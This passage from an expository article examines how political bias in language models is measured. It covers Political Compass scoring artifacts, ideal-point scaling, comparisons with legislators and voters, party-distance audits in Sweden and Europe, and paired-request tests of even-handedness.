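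Another respondent always picks the first option, which is "strongly disagree" in the standard order. On the economic axis the answers cancel, because agreement counts as left-wing for nine statements and right-wing for the other nine. But on the social axis, agreement counts one way for 31 statements and the other way for 12, which leaves 19 answers uncancelled. At half of 0.47 points each, they should move the score by about 4.5 points. *Navigating the digital spectrum* gives the position as (0, +4.36), well toward the authoritarian end.

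The size of that number is plausible, but the sign is probably wrong. The reported sign would mean that authoritarians disagree with most of the social statements, and other evidence suggests the opposite. A habit of agreeing shifts this test's score to the right, as the first section mentioned. One prompt in *Navigating the digital spectrum* told models to accept the premise of each statement. Models then agreed more with claims such as one about racial superiority, and the social score moved toward the authoritarian end in all 12 versions tested. A respondent who always strongly disagrees therefore probably scores near −4.36, and one who always strongly agrees near +4.36. Either respondent would end up more than four points from the centre without reading the statements.

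The last respondent always agrees, whatever the statement and wherever "agree" appears in the list. Their score drifts along the social axis for the same reason, but this effect is harder to remove. An auditor can cancel a preference for the first option by reversing the list, because the first option becomes "strongly agree" and moves the score equally far in the opposite direction. The researchers did this, and also reversed the letters or numbers attached to the options. Averaging over all four arrangements puts a respondent who follows position or labels at (0, 0), but doesn't change the score of one who always agrees. Rewriting each statement into its opposite, as Faulborn and colleagues did, would expose the habit of always agreeing.

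A model can therefore land near the centre because its answers are moderate, because its strong answers cancel out, or because it isn't responding to the statements at all. To tell these apart, the researchers took each model's most likely answer to every statement and counted how often it was one of the two "strongly" options, and how often it pointed left on an economic statement or libertarian on a social one. Random answers would score 50 percent on the second measure. The researchers averaged the 31 social statements where agreement points one way separately from the 12 where it points the other way, so that a model that always agrees would also score 50 percent.

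The table shows results for two of Google's Gemma 3 models, one with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 27 billion. Each cell lists the economic figure first and the social figure second.

| Model and instructions | "Strongly" answers | Answers toward the libertarian left |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, no role | 79% / 78% | 50% / 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B, no role | 61% / 57% | 71% / 70% |
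| Gemma 3 27B, told to be a centrist | 21% / 26% | 64% / 71% |

The smallest model scores near the centre of the compass, but not because its answers are moderate. It chooses a "strongly" option almost four times out of five, in directions that match chance. When the researchers told the larger model to be a centrist, its score moved toward the centre mostly because it chose weaker options, and few of its answers changed direction.

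### How much the wording, language and format matter

The researchers tested how far a score moves when the auditor changes something that shouldn't matter. They used eight models, four from the Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. They varied the language (14 in all), the introduction, the wording of the instructions, the order of question and options, and the option labels. In some runs they also told the model to play a political role, and varied the description of that role.

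Testing every combination would have taken 134,400 configurations per model and role, so the researchers sampled 300, spread out so that each language came up about 21 times and each style of label about 75 times. They repeated this for every role and for three levels of numerical precision, since people often compress models to run them more cheaply. In each configuration, the model answered all 62 statements. The researchers calculated the expected score from the probability the model gave to each option, without having it write anything.

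Language had one of the largest effects, often shifting scores by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. The wording of the instructions and the order of the options also had statistically significant effects on both axes for every model except the smallest. The same was true of the answer labels, apart from one model on the social axis. With 5,400 configurations per model, almost any real effect will be statistically significant, so the size of an effect matters more than its significance. A shift of 0.8 points is less than the average effect of moving one economic answer from one extreme to the other. It could reorder models with similar scores, but it wouldn't turn a strongly left-wing score into a right-wing one.

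Studies that compare single prompts have found bigger swings. Röttger and colleagues tried ten near-identical ways of asking for an opinion. When they asked Mistral 7B how it "perceives" the statements instead of asking for its "perspective", it moved from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5). GPT-3.5's answers switched between agreement and disagreement on 23 of the 62 statements, depending on the wording. For each model, the gap between its furthest positions was larger than the test's gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) describes such results as a sign of low test–retest reliability. These swings are not directly comparable with the 0.5 to 0.8 points, a typical shift averaged over many other settings, because Röttger and colleagues looked at extremes among ten prompts on older models. Still, most audits in their review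 used only one wording, so the auditors couldn't know whether its result was an extreme.

The effects of wording and language are also easy to confuse. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored 2.1 points further right on the economic axis in Spanish than in English, but the difference disappeared when they paraphrased the questionnaire in both languages. In English, the paraphrased version moved four of their five models right by 0.9 to 2.5 points, although they ran the two versions in separate sessions. The choice of translation mattered less. When they replaced the official Spanish and French versions with machine translations, 12 of the 13 clearest language differences kept their direction and remained robust.

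The answer format matters most when a model doesn't choose an option. Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the four options without requiring them to choose one. Three of the four GPT models never did, and even the most compliant model failed to give a usable answer about a quarter of the time. In a sample of the unusable replies, 95 percent included a statement that the model couldn't express an opinion, and 63 percent gave arguments for both sides. Such replies can reasonably be read as neutral, but the test has no way to record them.

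Having a model reason before it chooses an option can also change its score. In an English-only experiment in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Qwen models scored 1.9 points further left and 1.5 points more libertarian when they reasoned and wrote out an answer before choosing than when they chose directly. The comparison used only 12 matching configurations per model, so the exact figures are uncertain.

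After this averaging, most of the models still leaned toward the libertarian left, and the larger ones did so more consistently. From the smallest to the largest model, the share of economic answers that pointed left rose from 50 to 71 percent in the Gemma family and from 55 to 67 percent in the Qwen family. A preference for certain answer positions or labels can't explain this, because the four arrangements cancel it. A habit of disagreeing can't explain it either, because the economic statements were already balanced and the researchers balanced the social ones. Still, even the largest Gemma model pointed right on nearly three economic statements in ten.

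Other audits put models in the same region. Both models in Röttger and colleagues' wording experiment stayed there for all ten prompts. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found the same for 14 of the 15 combinations of model and language they tested, and the exception, GPT-3.5 in French, fell just outside the region on the social axis. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), which used the test to check fine-tuned models, also found its unmodified baseline there after averaging across two orders of the answer options and scoring the answers on the official site.

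All these audits use the same 62 statements and, as far as anyone can tell, nearly the same weights. Averaging over 300 prompts removes the influence of any one prompt, but it doesn't correct a questionable coding, which affects all 300 in the same way. The result is good evidence that larger models consistently give answers this test codes as libertarian-left. More prompts won't show whether that coding is sensible, which is the same kind of question the conquest item raised for the Post.

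### Why auditors keep using it

The main arguments for the test are that it takes little computing time and that many people have used it. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, had seven models answer it while playing 200,000 invented characters, which produced more than 260 million responses. They accept that two axes and four options leave out much of what people believe, but argue that longer answers would have made a study of that size impractical. The computing times in *Navigating the digital spectrum* support this argument. Reading off answers directly, in 14 languages and at three levels of precision, took about 40 hours of processor time, while the English-only experiment with written answers took about 672.

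Using a fixed test does save work, but using the same statements is not enough to make scores comparable. A score from one English prompt and a score averaged over 14 languages come from different instruments, even if both are positions on the Political Compass.

An auditor can also keep the statements and drop the official weights. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, asked ChatGPT the questions 100 times as itself, then had it answer as a Democrat and as a Republican. Its own answers more closely resembled the Democrat's. The researchers argued that the test's psychometric quality therefore mattered little, since each statement served as its own comparison. This method avoids the secret scoring key but relies on ChatGPT's imitations of a Democrat and a Republican. If those are caricatures, the comparison will be inaccurate.

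*Navigating the digital spectrum* recommends that anyone who uses the coordinates read them as "relative positions within a static, historical framework". The statements date from 2001, and (0, 0) may not match the average view of any public today. The scores show that Gemma 3 27B gave more libertarian-left answers than Gemma 3 4B under the same conditions, but on their own they don't show that it is to the left of the average voter. The researchers also suggest reporting the average score over many configurations, and how much the score varied between them, rather than relying on a single run. Levy Yeyati and colleagues would also keep the languages separate, because an average over English, Spanish and French can describe a position that no user of the model encounters.

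## What is lost when many issues become one score

Two models can disagree on every question and still get the same score. The model in the first section's example scored zero under key A, with two answers on each side. A model that gave the opposite answer to all four questions would also have scored zero.

Political scientists have the same problem with legislators, who vote on hundreds of unrelated subjects. They have methods for summarising each legislator's votes as a position on a line, and some auditors now apply these methods to language models.

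### From votes to an ideal point

An ideal point is a position that an analyst estimates from a pattern of votes or answers, on a scale that all the respondents share. The underlying theory is that each legislator has a most preferred policy and usually votes for whichever option lies closer to it. In the version that Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004) set out in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, the probability that legislator i votes yes on bill j is

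P(yes) = Φ(aⱼθᵢ − bⱼ)

θᵢ is the legislator's ideal point. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50 percent. The number aⱼ is how sharply the bill divides people along the line, and its sign shows which end favours the bill. Together with aⱼ, bⱼ fixes where the division falls. A legislator at bⱼ/aⱼ is equally likely to vote either way, because that point is halfway between the policy a yes vote would bring and the policy a no vote would bring.

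If a bill has a = 2 and b = 1, a legislator at 0.5 has a 50 percent chance of voting yes, one at 1.5 has a 98 percent chance, and one at −0.5 has a 2 percent chance. If a were zero, every legislator would have the same chance of voting yes, so we could learn nothing about their positions from the vote. Educational testers use the same equation, with θ as a student's ability and b as the difficulty of a question.

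The sign of a serves as the scoring key, and its size serves as the weight. The computer estimates both from who votes with whom, so nobody has to decide whether lower tariffs are right-wing. But more than one set of values fits the votes equally well. All the predicted probabilities stay the same if an analyst doubles every θ and halves every a, adds three to every θ and adjusts the b's to match, or reverses the sign of every θ and every a.

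These versions fit any voting data equally well, so the analyst has to fix the zero, the unit and the direction. Clinton and colleagues compare this to temperature, which has no numerical value until someone chooses Fahrenheit or centigrade. One solution is to put the liberal senator Edward Kennedy at −1 and the conservative senator Jesse Helms at +1. Another is to set the average to zero and the standard deviation to one, but left and right can still swap places. With two dimensions, the analyst has to fix the positions of three legislators, because the axes can also rotate.

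Zero on such a scale is therefore either the average legislator or the midpoint between Kennedy and Helms, and neither is necessarily politically neutral. These choices determine which end of the scale comes first, but they don't otherwise affect the order of the respondents or the relative distances between them.

### The case for one dimension

In Congress, a member's position on a single dimension predicts their votes very well. Clinton and colleagues fitted a one-dimensional model to 444,326 individual votes in the House of Representatives that sat from 1999 to 2001, and it classified 89.9 percent of them correctly. Of the 1,073 roll calls, 93.8 percent helped to distinguish members along that dimension.

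Some of this success is easy, because many votes are lopsided and a guess that everyone sides with the majority is usually right. *Polarization and Ideology* (Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks, 2014) uses a stricter measure that counts only the improvement over that guess. If 40 of 100 senators vote no, guessing that all vote yes produces 40 errors, and a scale that produces four has removed 90 percent of them. Even by this measure, one dimension comes close to a perfect score in recent Senates, and a second adds almost nothing.

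A single axis separates Democrats from Republicans in Congress almost completely, and readers understand it immediately. A score on that axis also draws on every answer, so it is steadier than a score for a single issue. One number may be enough for an auditor who wants to know which party's voters a model resembles, or whether an update has moved the model along the axis.

### When a good fit is misleading

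Ordinary voters' opinions are much less consistent across issues than legislators' are. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), by the political scientist Philip Converse, examined how closely people's opinions on different subjects are related. Later researchers cite it, along with work by John Zaller, for the finding that fewer than 20 percent of voters hold ideologically consistent views. For everyone else, a view on abortion is weak evidence about their view on taxes, and a single score leaves out much of what they think.

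Even among legislators, a good fit doesn't show that only one kind of disagreement exists. Aldrich and colleagues demonstrated this with 3,600 simulations of legislatures whose members' preferences they knew. Each legislature had 101 members in two parties, with preferences on one to 20 separate issues. The parties' average positions were the same in some legislatures and far apart on up to four issues in others. Members voted on random proposals, and the researchers fed 525 votes from each legislature into W-NOMINATE, the most widely used program for scaling votes.

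When the parties had the same average preferences, a few dimensions explained the votes well only if the members' preferences really had just a few dimensions. Once the parties were moderately far apart, the votes looked one-dimensional whether the members had preferences on one issue, seven or 15. The parties had to be about as far apart as they were in the Senate of 1959–60, perhaps the least polarised since the Second World War. At that distance, party membership predicts most votes, and the members' other disagreements look like random error.

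The researchers then scaled each party separately, which removes the gap. In the simulations, this gave a much better idea of the true number of dimensions. In the real Senate from 1945 to 2010, the full record looks more and more one-dimensional, while the votes within each party show hardly any such trend. The researchers don't present this as a formal test, and their simulations assume that votes dividing a party reach the floor at random. They accept that one or two dimensions predict most votes, but they object to treating a good summary of the votes as a description of the preferences behind them.

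The number of dimensions an analyst finds also depends on how broadly they pool the votes. *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered* finds that the one-dimensional pattern in whole Congresses mostly disappears within individual bills and policy areas, where several dimensions are the norm.

The main axis in Congress reflects whatever divides the parties at the time. Civil rights and abortion used to split both parties, but positions on them now follow the main axis. A model placed on this axis is scored by how much its answers resemble one party's. A model that combines views that neither party combines ends up somewhere in the middle.

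A score in the middle of a single scale can hide other differences between people, as X's Community Notes shows. The system places every user's viewpoint on one axis and publishes a user-written correction to a post only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the underlying model to 212.9 million ratings with two axes. One was left-right politics, and they interpret the other, which is largely independent of politics, as trust in institutions. Adding this second axis improved predictions of ratings not used to fit the model, while a third axis added little.

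When a note divides people over institutions, a one-axis model scores it as only weakly polarising and not very helpful, and loses the fact that one camp supports it. The names of the axes are still a matter of interpretation. The ratings do not determine how the axes are rotated, so Andreou and Sirivianos chose to point the main axis toward the largest source of disagreement.

### The same models beside three groups

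Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, put 43 models on the scales that political scientists use for people. They told the models to pretend to be a member of the House, a Supreme Court justice or a voter, and gave them the same bills, cases and survey questions that real members, justices and voters had faced. Each comparison is missing a few of the models.

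| Compared with | Questions | Where the models landed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,327 members of Congress since 2007 | 1,221 bills | Mostly between the parties on the main axis |
| 16 Supreme Court justices | 1,749 cases from 2006 to 2026 | All left of Roberts and Kennedy, some left of Jackson |
| 60,000 respondents to a 2022 election survey | 46 policy questions | All on the Democratic side, some beyond the average strong Democrat |

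For the court, the researchers estimated ideal points and fixed the direction by putting Antonin Scalia on the positive side and Ruth Bader Ginsburg on the negative side. For the voters, they used the first principal component. On that scale, strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. The most conservative models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Phi 3.5 MoE, were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

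Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the models look moderate compared with legislators and justices but strikingly liberal compared with voters. The models' order also depends on the comparison group. GLM 5 Turbo is one of the most conservative models on the scale for Congress and one of the most liberal on the scale for voters, while Phi 3.5 MoE moves in the opposite direction.

The voter comparison is probably more informative, because survey questions are directly about policies. The researchers note that the text of a bill or case rarely makes clear which answer is liberal, and that the models' votes scatter as a result. A model whose votes follow neither party scores between them even if it has no consistent politics, like the random respondent on the Political Compass. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, was among the most liberal on the scales for both Congress and the court. But when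 the researchers shuffled the answer options for a set of bills, its votes agreed no better than chance (a kappa of −0.10).

The models also look liberal on the second axis for Congress, which scholars usually associate with civil rights and social justice. This result is hard to interpret because the description of the axis contradicts itself. Aldahoul and colleagues first call its positive end conservative, then write that most models are well above the Republicans, on the liberal side.

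The survey scale's single component explains only 32 percent of the variation in the 46 answers, so a person's position on it leaves most of the differences between people's answers unexplained. The other 68 percent includes noise and opinions specific to one question, so it doesn't prove that voters have several distinct ideologies. The 32 percent isn't comparable with the 89.9 percent for the House, which is the share of guesses that were correct.

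Changes to the prompt mattered less than the comparison group. The researchers reworded the voter prompt and, in a separate version, dropped the instruction to pretend. For the 33 models that answered under every version, average agreement with the original answers was a kappa of about 0.7 to 0.8. Asking models to answer "as an LLM" made several refuse, and the 33 models' agreement with the original answers fell to 0.62.

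### Three ways to be moderate

As with the Political Compass, a middle score can come from moderate opinions, no opinions, or strong opinions that cancel out. Political scientists disagree about which is most common among voters. Aldahoul and colleagues describe a 2023 exchange in which Fowler and colleagues concluded that most apparent moderates hold centrist views on individual issues. Broockman and Lauderdale replied that this conclusion was an artifact of the statistical model used to reach it, and that a mix of strong opposing opinions better describes most American voters.

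Aldahoul and colleagues write in their abstract that language models, "much like moderate voters", appear moderate because they hold strongly partisan positions that offset each other. To measure this, they coded each conservative survey answer as +1 and each liberal one as −1, then calculated the variance of each respondent's answers. They interpret high variance as ideological inconsistency.

But the variance adds nothing to the average. The square of +1 or −1 is always 1, so

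variance = 1 − mean²

If liberal answers score −1 and conservative answers score +1, a respondent who gives half of each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One who gives 80 percent liberal answers has a mean of −0.6 and a variance of 0.64. The variance depends only on how far the mean is from 0, so it can't show whether the conservative answers are all about policing or spread over every subject.

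The statistic also can't distinguish the three kinds of moderate. The survey offered only "support" and "oppose", so someone with mild views, someone with strong conflicting views, and someone who answered by tossing a coin would all support some proposals from each side and get a variance near 1.

The paper's second measure, based on how precisely a model like the one for legislators can estimate each respondent's position, has much the same problem. As Aldahoul and colleagues explain, the questions locate respondents most precisely in the middle of the scale and least precisely at the ends, so this measure also depends heavily on where the respondent stands.

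The paper's own results illustrate the formula. The researchers compared three base models, which are trained only to continue text, with their instruction-tuned versions, which are trained further to work as chatbots. They asked each version the survey questions ten times, reversed the order of the options in half the runs and took the most common answer to each question. The last column shows how far tuning moved each model on the scale for voters.

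| Model | Conservative answers, base | Variance, base | Conservative answers, tuned | Variance, tuned | Shift to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 37% | 0.97 | 20% | 0.67 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 0.77 | 17% | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46% | 1.00 | 20% | 0.63 | 3.4 |

Both Llama versions answered all 46 questions, so their figures are easy to check. The percentages correspond to 12 and 8 conservative answers, and the formula then gives the reported variances of 0.77 and 0.57. Falcon's base version gave no valid answer to five questions, and its figures match if the 37 percent is a share of all 46 questions.

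After tuning, all three models scored close to the average strong Democrat, and the 2024 edition of the survey gave similar results. This supports Hagendorff's point that much of the leftward lean appears in the later stages of training. Because the variance also falls, Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that tuning makes a model's ideology more coherent. But by the formula, the fall in variance is the same finding as the shift to the left.

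The base models' position near the centre is also ambiguous. Qwen's base version gave 46 percent conservative answers, close to the 50 percent expected from random choice. Its answers were fairly stable when the options changed places, so it wasn't simply choosing by position, but stable answers can still lack any political pattern.

The variances also fit poorly with the abstract's comparison to moderate voters. The models' average variance is 0.60, which corresponds to about 82 percent of answers on one side. Strong partisans are almost the same at 0.61 (about 81 percent), while the median voter is at 0.79 (about 73 percent). The typical model therefore gives mostly liberal answers on the survey, with a minority of conservative ones, unlike a moderate whose positions cancel out. The paper itself describes the models as about as consistent as the most partisan voters.

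The models look more evenly divided on bills and court cases, where the researchers counted how often each model sided with the usual Republican or Democratic vote. The researchers describe the result as essentially a 50/50 split. That roughly fits the court cases, where the median variance of 0.99 implies a split of about 55 to 45, but not the bills, where 0.66 implies about 79 to 21. These figures also aren't comparable with those for legislators and justices, whose variance measures how often they broke with their own party.

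### Looking at each issue separately

Separate scores for each issue can show whether a model's positions really offset each other. Aldahoul and colleagues calculated them for 39 models on a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican. These are some of the results for 2022:

| Issue | Median voter | GPT-4o | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Phi 3.5 MoE |
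|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 0.39 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Gun control | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.06 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.00 | −0.46 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | −0.34 | −0.34 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Climate | 0.14 | −0.26 | −0.26 | 0.37 | −0.65 |
| Police | 0.43 | −0.52 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 1.45 |
| Government spending | 0.25 | −0.24 | −0.05 | −0.24 | 0.02 |

GPT-4o is close to strong Democrats or to their left on every topic. Mistral Large looks similar except on policing, where it is close to strong Republicans. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is more conservative than the average strong Republican on gun control and more liberal than the average strong Democrat on healthcare and spending. With an eighth topic, executive orders, included, Claude's scores average 0.34 and the median voter's average 0.30. That average would make Claude look like a typical American voter,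 although the two are far apart on guns, abortion and healthcare.

Offsetting positions exist, but only some models have strong ones. Ten of the 39 models were more conservative than the average strong Republican on at least one issue in 2022. Across both survey years, about 3 percent of all issue scores were that conservative, and roughly half were more liberal than the average strong Democrat. The leftward lean was widest on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most models fell between the two partisan averages.

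A score below zero is less extreme than it sounds. Zero is the average for strong Democrats, and some of them give a few conservative answers, so anyone who gives only liberal answers will score below zero, as many strong Democrats would.

The issue scores are also rough, because each is based on four to eight questions. On healthcare, 32 of the 39 models have the same score, which suggests that they gave the same answers. Changing a few questions can change a score substantially. On the 2024 survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still scored as strongly Republican on guns and police (0.99), but its abortion score fell from 0.70 to −0.21. Because an issue score combines several questions, it can hide disagreements just as an overall score does.

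Real conversations with chatbots provide more evidence about offsetting positions. Aldahoul and colleagues gave five newer models political questions that Americans had asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three AI judges, who didn't know which model had written which answer, labelled each answer conservative, neutral or liberal. Over 883 conversations, the share of liberal answers exceeded the share of conservative ones by 6.3 percentage points for the old GPT models and 7.1 points for Grok 4.1 Fast, so they look almost identical by that measure.

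| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Net liberal lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | +6.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | +7.1 |

The old GPT models were usually neutral, while Grok took sides more often, tending to be conservative on war and surveillance and liberal on criminal justice and economic systems. Because the judges could choose "neutral", this comparison can distinguish a model that stays out of disputes from one that takes the conservative side on some issues and the liberal side on others, which the survey's variance could not do.

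The labels are open to question. Agreement between two judges averaged a kappa of only 0.38. The judges also labelled 59.4 percent of Grok's answers to 66 prompts about Nazi alternate history as conservative, which would account for about a third of all its conservative answers. It is unclear whether a story about a different outcome to the Second World War reveals anything about conservatism, and the Washington Post's question about conquest raises the same kind of coding problem.

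The researchers needed separate issue scores for an experiment on persuasion. If a model is liberal overall but conservative on guns, its average would predict the wrong effect on someone who asks it about guns. In the experiment, 1,523 Americans considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, in most cases after a three-minute chat with a model chosen for its position on that topic. Models instructed to argue for one side shifted people's answers by 10.6 percentage points more than models without such instructions. Those without them had no detectable effect (−0.2 points), even though the researchers had picked them from the most liberal and most conservative models on each issue.

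## Choosing the neutral point

To call a model biased, an auditor has to compare its score with the score an unbiased model would get. If S is the model's score and S₀ is the neutral point, then

bias = S − S₀

The choice of S₀ determines which model looks closest to neutral. Say models A, B and C score −0.4, −0.1 and +0.3 on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). If S₀ is 0, B looks closest to neutral. If the auditor sets S₀ to −0.35 because the average voter scores there, A does, and if S₀ is +0.2, C does. The gap between any two models on the same instrument stays the same, because S₀ is subtracted from both scores.

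Some auditors choose a position on the left-right axis as their neutral point, such as the test's own zero, the average citizen's position or the midpoint between parties. Others set a standard for the model's replies, such as equal help with opposing requests. A model can meet that standard without occupying any particular position on the axis.

### The test's zero and the average citizen

An auditor who reports raw Political Compass coordinates accepts the test's own zero, though a model can score near it by answering at random. Using public opinion as the zero gives it a clearer meaning. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, a tool that compares models' answers with opinion polls. In Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*, Santurkar says that some models mostly express the dominant views of certain groups, and argues that models should match human opinion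 more closely. Measured against public opinion, most models lean left in the United States, as the previous section's comparison with voters showed.

The average citizen is a poor standard when most people are wrong about a fact, because a model that gives the correct answer then counts as biased. It also works badly when opinion is split. If half the public wants to ban something and half wants no limits on it, the average is a compromise that neither half wants. The auditor also has to choose which country's public to use. Most Americans support the death penalty, so a model that opposes it is left of the American average, but it may be close to the average in another country.

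### The midpoint between parties

Parties' positions are on record, so an auditor can also look for the middle of a party system. Before Sweden's September 2026 election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*. They gave each model 77 writing tasks, such as drafting a speech or a social media caption, on each of 107 political issues. Each task had a neutral, a positive and a negative wording, for 148,302 requests in total. An AI judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the replies into categories from entirely for a proposal (+2) to entirely against it (−2). For 97 of the issues, the researchers could compare each model's average under the neutral wording with the positions of the eight parties in parliament.

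In October, Chalmers University of Technology's press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reported that the models usually ended up in the middle of Swedish politics and that only Grok stood out. The paper's figures are harder to summarise. The table shows the average distance between models and four of the parties, from 0 (identical positions) to 4 (the maximum). The Social Democrats lead the left bloc and the Moderates lead the right, while the Left Party and the Sweden Democrats are at the left and right ends.

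| Model | Social Democrats | Moderates | Left Party | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.72 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.73 | 1.71 |
| Mistral Large | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.71 | 1.74 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.92 | 1.57 |

Grok is the most neutral of the six models if neutral means equally far from the two leading parties, but if it means equally far from the parties at the ends of the scale, Claude is the most neutral and Grok is on the right. Neither ranking is secure, because no model was closer to one party than to another by a statistically significant margin. Comparing Grok with the other models gives better evidence that it is unusual. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok averaged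 +1.22, while the other five averaged −0.03.

The distances are also hard to interpret for a model that writes balanced text. The researchers took the parties' positions from online questionnaires that match voters with parties, which code every position as ±1 or ±2 and never as neutral. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text on every issue would therefore be at least 1 point from every party. Its distance from a party would be 1 plus the share of issues on which that party takes a strong position (±2), so it would seem closest to the party with the mildest views. For a party with strong positions on half the issues, the distance would be 1.5, about what the table shows for the Social Democrats. This matters most for OpenAI's model, which gave mostly neutral replies on 77 of the 107 issues.

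Some of the apparent moderation may come from how the requests are worded. The paper's example of a neutral request asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites support. No model wrote mostly negative text about any issue when the request was neutral. On average, the five models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), although the two proposals are politically opposed. If a model tends to support whatever it is asked to write about, its support for left-wing and right-wing proposals cancels out and it scores as moderate. Bruinsma and colleagues acknowledge that the wording and choice of issues may explain the lack of negative majorities. They also hadn't finished checking the AI judge's labels against human ones.

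They note that all the models leaned toward the Democrats in a similar American test, and suggest that the results differ partly because Swedish politics is further left overall. That is plausible, and it would mean that a model could be left-wing by American standards and centrist by Swedish ones without changing its answers. But the two tests used different languages and issues, so comparing them doesn't show this directly.

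Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) did find that models leaned left in a study of three other European countries. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, they had models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions. In all three countries, the models voted most like left-wing and green parties and least like right-wing ones.

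The models were older and mostly small, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, which may explain part of the disagreement with the Swedish results. They had to vote for or against each motion, with abstention allowed only in Spain, so they couldn't give the balanced replies that were common in Sweden. A tendency to agree can also skew forced votes toward the parties that support the most motions.

Chen and colleagues' figures also show how much the choice of neutral point matters. They fitted a formula that predicts experts' ratings of parties from the parties' votes, then applied it to the models. In the Netherlands, the models scored about 4 to 6 on the economic scale, which runs from 0 (left) to 10 (right). That is the middle of the scale, but Chen and colleagues call it centre-left because progressive Dutch parties fall in the same range. On the cultural scale, the models scored around 5 or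 6, close to moderate and mildly traditional parties and far from the progressive ones, which scored 1 or 2.

### Equal help for opposing requests

An auditor can avoid looking for a middle position by checking whether a model treats opposing users alike. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair covering the same topic from opposing political perspectives. An AI judge compares the two replies for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model would get a low score for writing three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, but would pass if it wrote an equally good one-sided essay for each.

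In Anthropic's November 2025 test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 95 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94 percent, which Anthropic considers too close to separate. GPT-5 scored 89 percent and Llama 4 66 percent. GPT-5's score may be lower partly because it ran without a system prompt. Gemini also ran without one, but the other models had theirs, and Anthropic found that system prompts can make a substantial difference. Claude also had an advantage, because Anthropic trains it to be even-handed and its system prompt asks it to be. The result is good evidence that Claude meets Anthropic's standard, but other standards might rank it differently.

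Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main judge. GPT-5 agreed with it on 92 percent of the pairs in a subsample, whereas human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85 percent of the time. In an appendix, Anthropic reports that the two AI judges differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Comparing paired replies still requires a definition of equal treatment, though not of the centre.

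Chen and colleagues ran a stricter version of this test. They showed each model the same motion with and without a party's name attached, and calculated how much the name changed its support:

EBI(x) = 100 × average of (R with party x − R with no party)

R is 1 for a vote in favour and 0 for a vote against. An index of −10 means that naming the party reduced support by 10 percentage points. The neutral point is 0, and since the motion's text is identical each time, no one has to judge whether two requests mirror each other. Naming right-wing parties reduced support most consistently, especially for GPT-4o mini, which showed the pattern in all three countries. The effect wasn't always ideological, since Mistral 7B became less supportive when almost any Norwegian party was named.

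Equal treatment can be the wrong standard when the two sides don't have equal evidence. A model that wrote equally convincing essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would pass a paired test. Even the test with party names can mislead, because a party's name carries information about what a statement means. The meaning of a vague call to "review" asylum rules depends on whether the party making it wants to abolish asylum or expand it.

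### Both sides in one reply

The Washington Post's "both" label sets a different standard, requiring a single reply to include arguments from each side. Anthropic measured something similar by counting how often a reply acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 did so 46 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 35 percent, Grok 4 34 percent and Llama 4 31 percent, with Gemini and GPT-5 lower still. Gemini scored best on equal treatment and Llama by far the worst, but Llama acknowledged opposing views more often than Gemini did.

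The two standards conflict when a user asks for a persuasive essay. Equal treatment allows a one-sided essay as long as a user arguing the other side would get one just as good. The both-sides standard counts the essay as a failure, which seems wrong if the user is preparing for a debate and asked for only one side.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) makes an exception for such requests. OpenAI splits bias into five kinds of behaviour, and an AI judge scores each reply on all of them:

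- dismissing the user's viewpoint (user invalidation)
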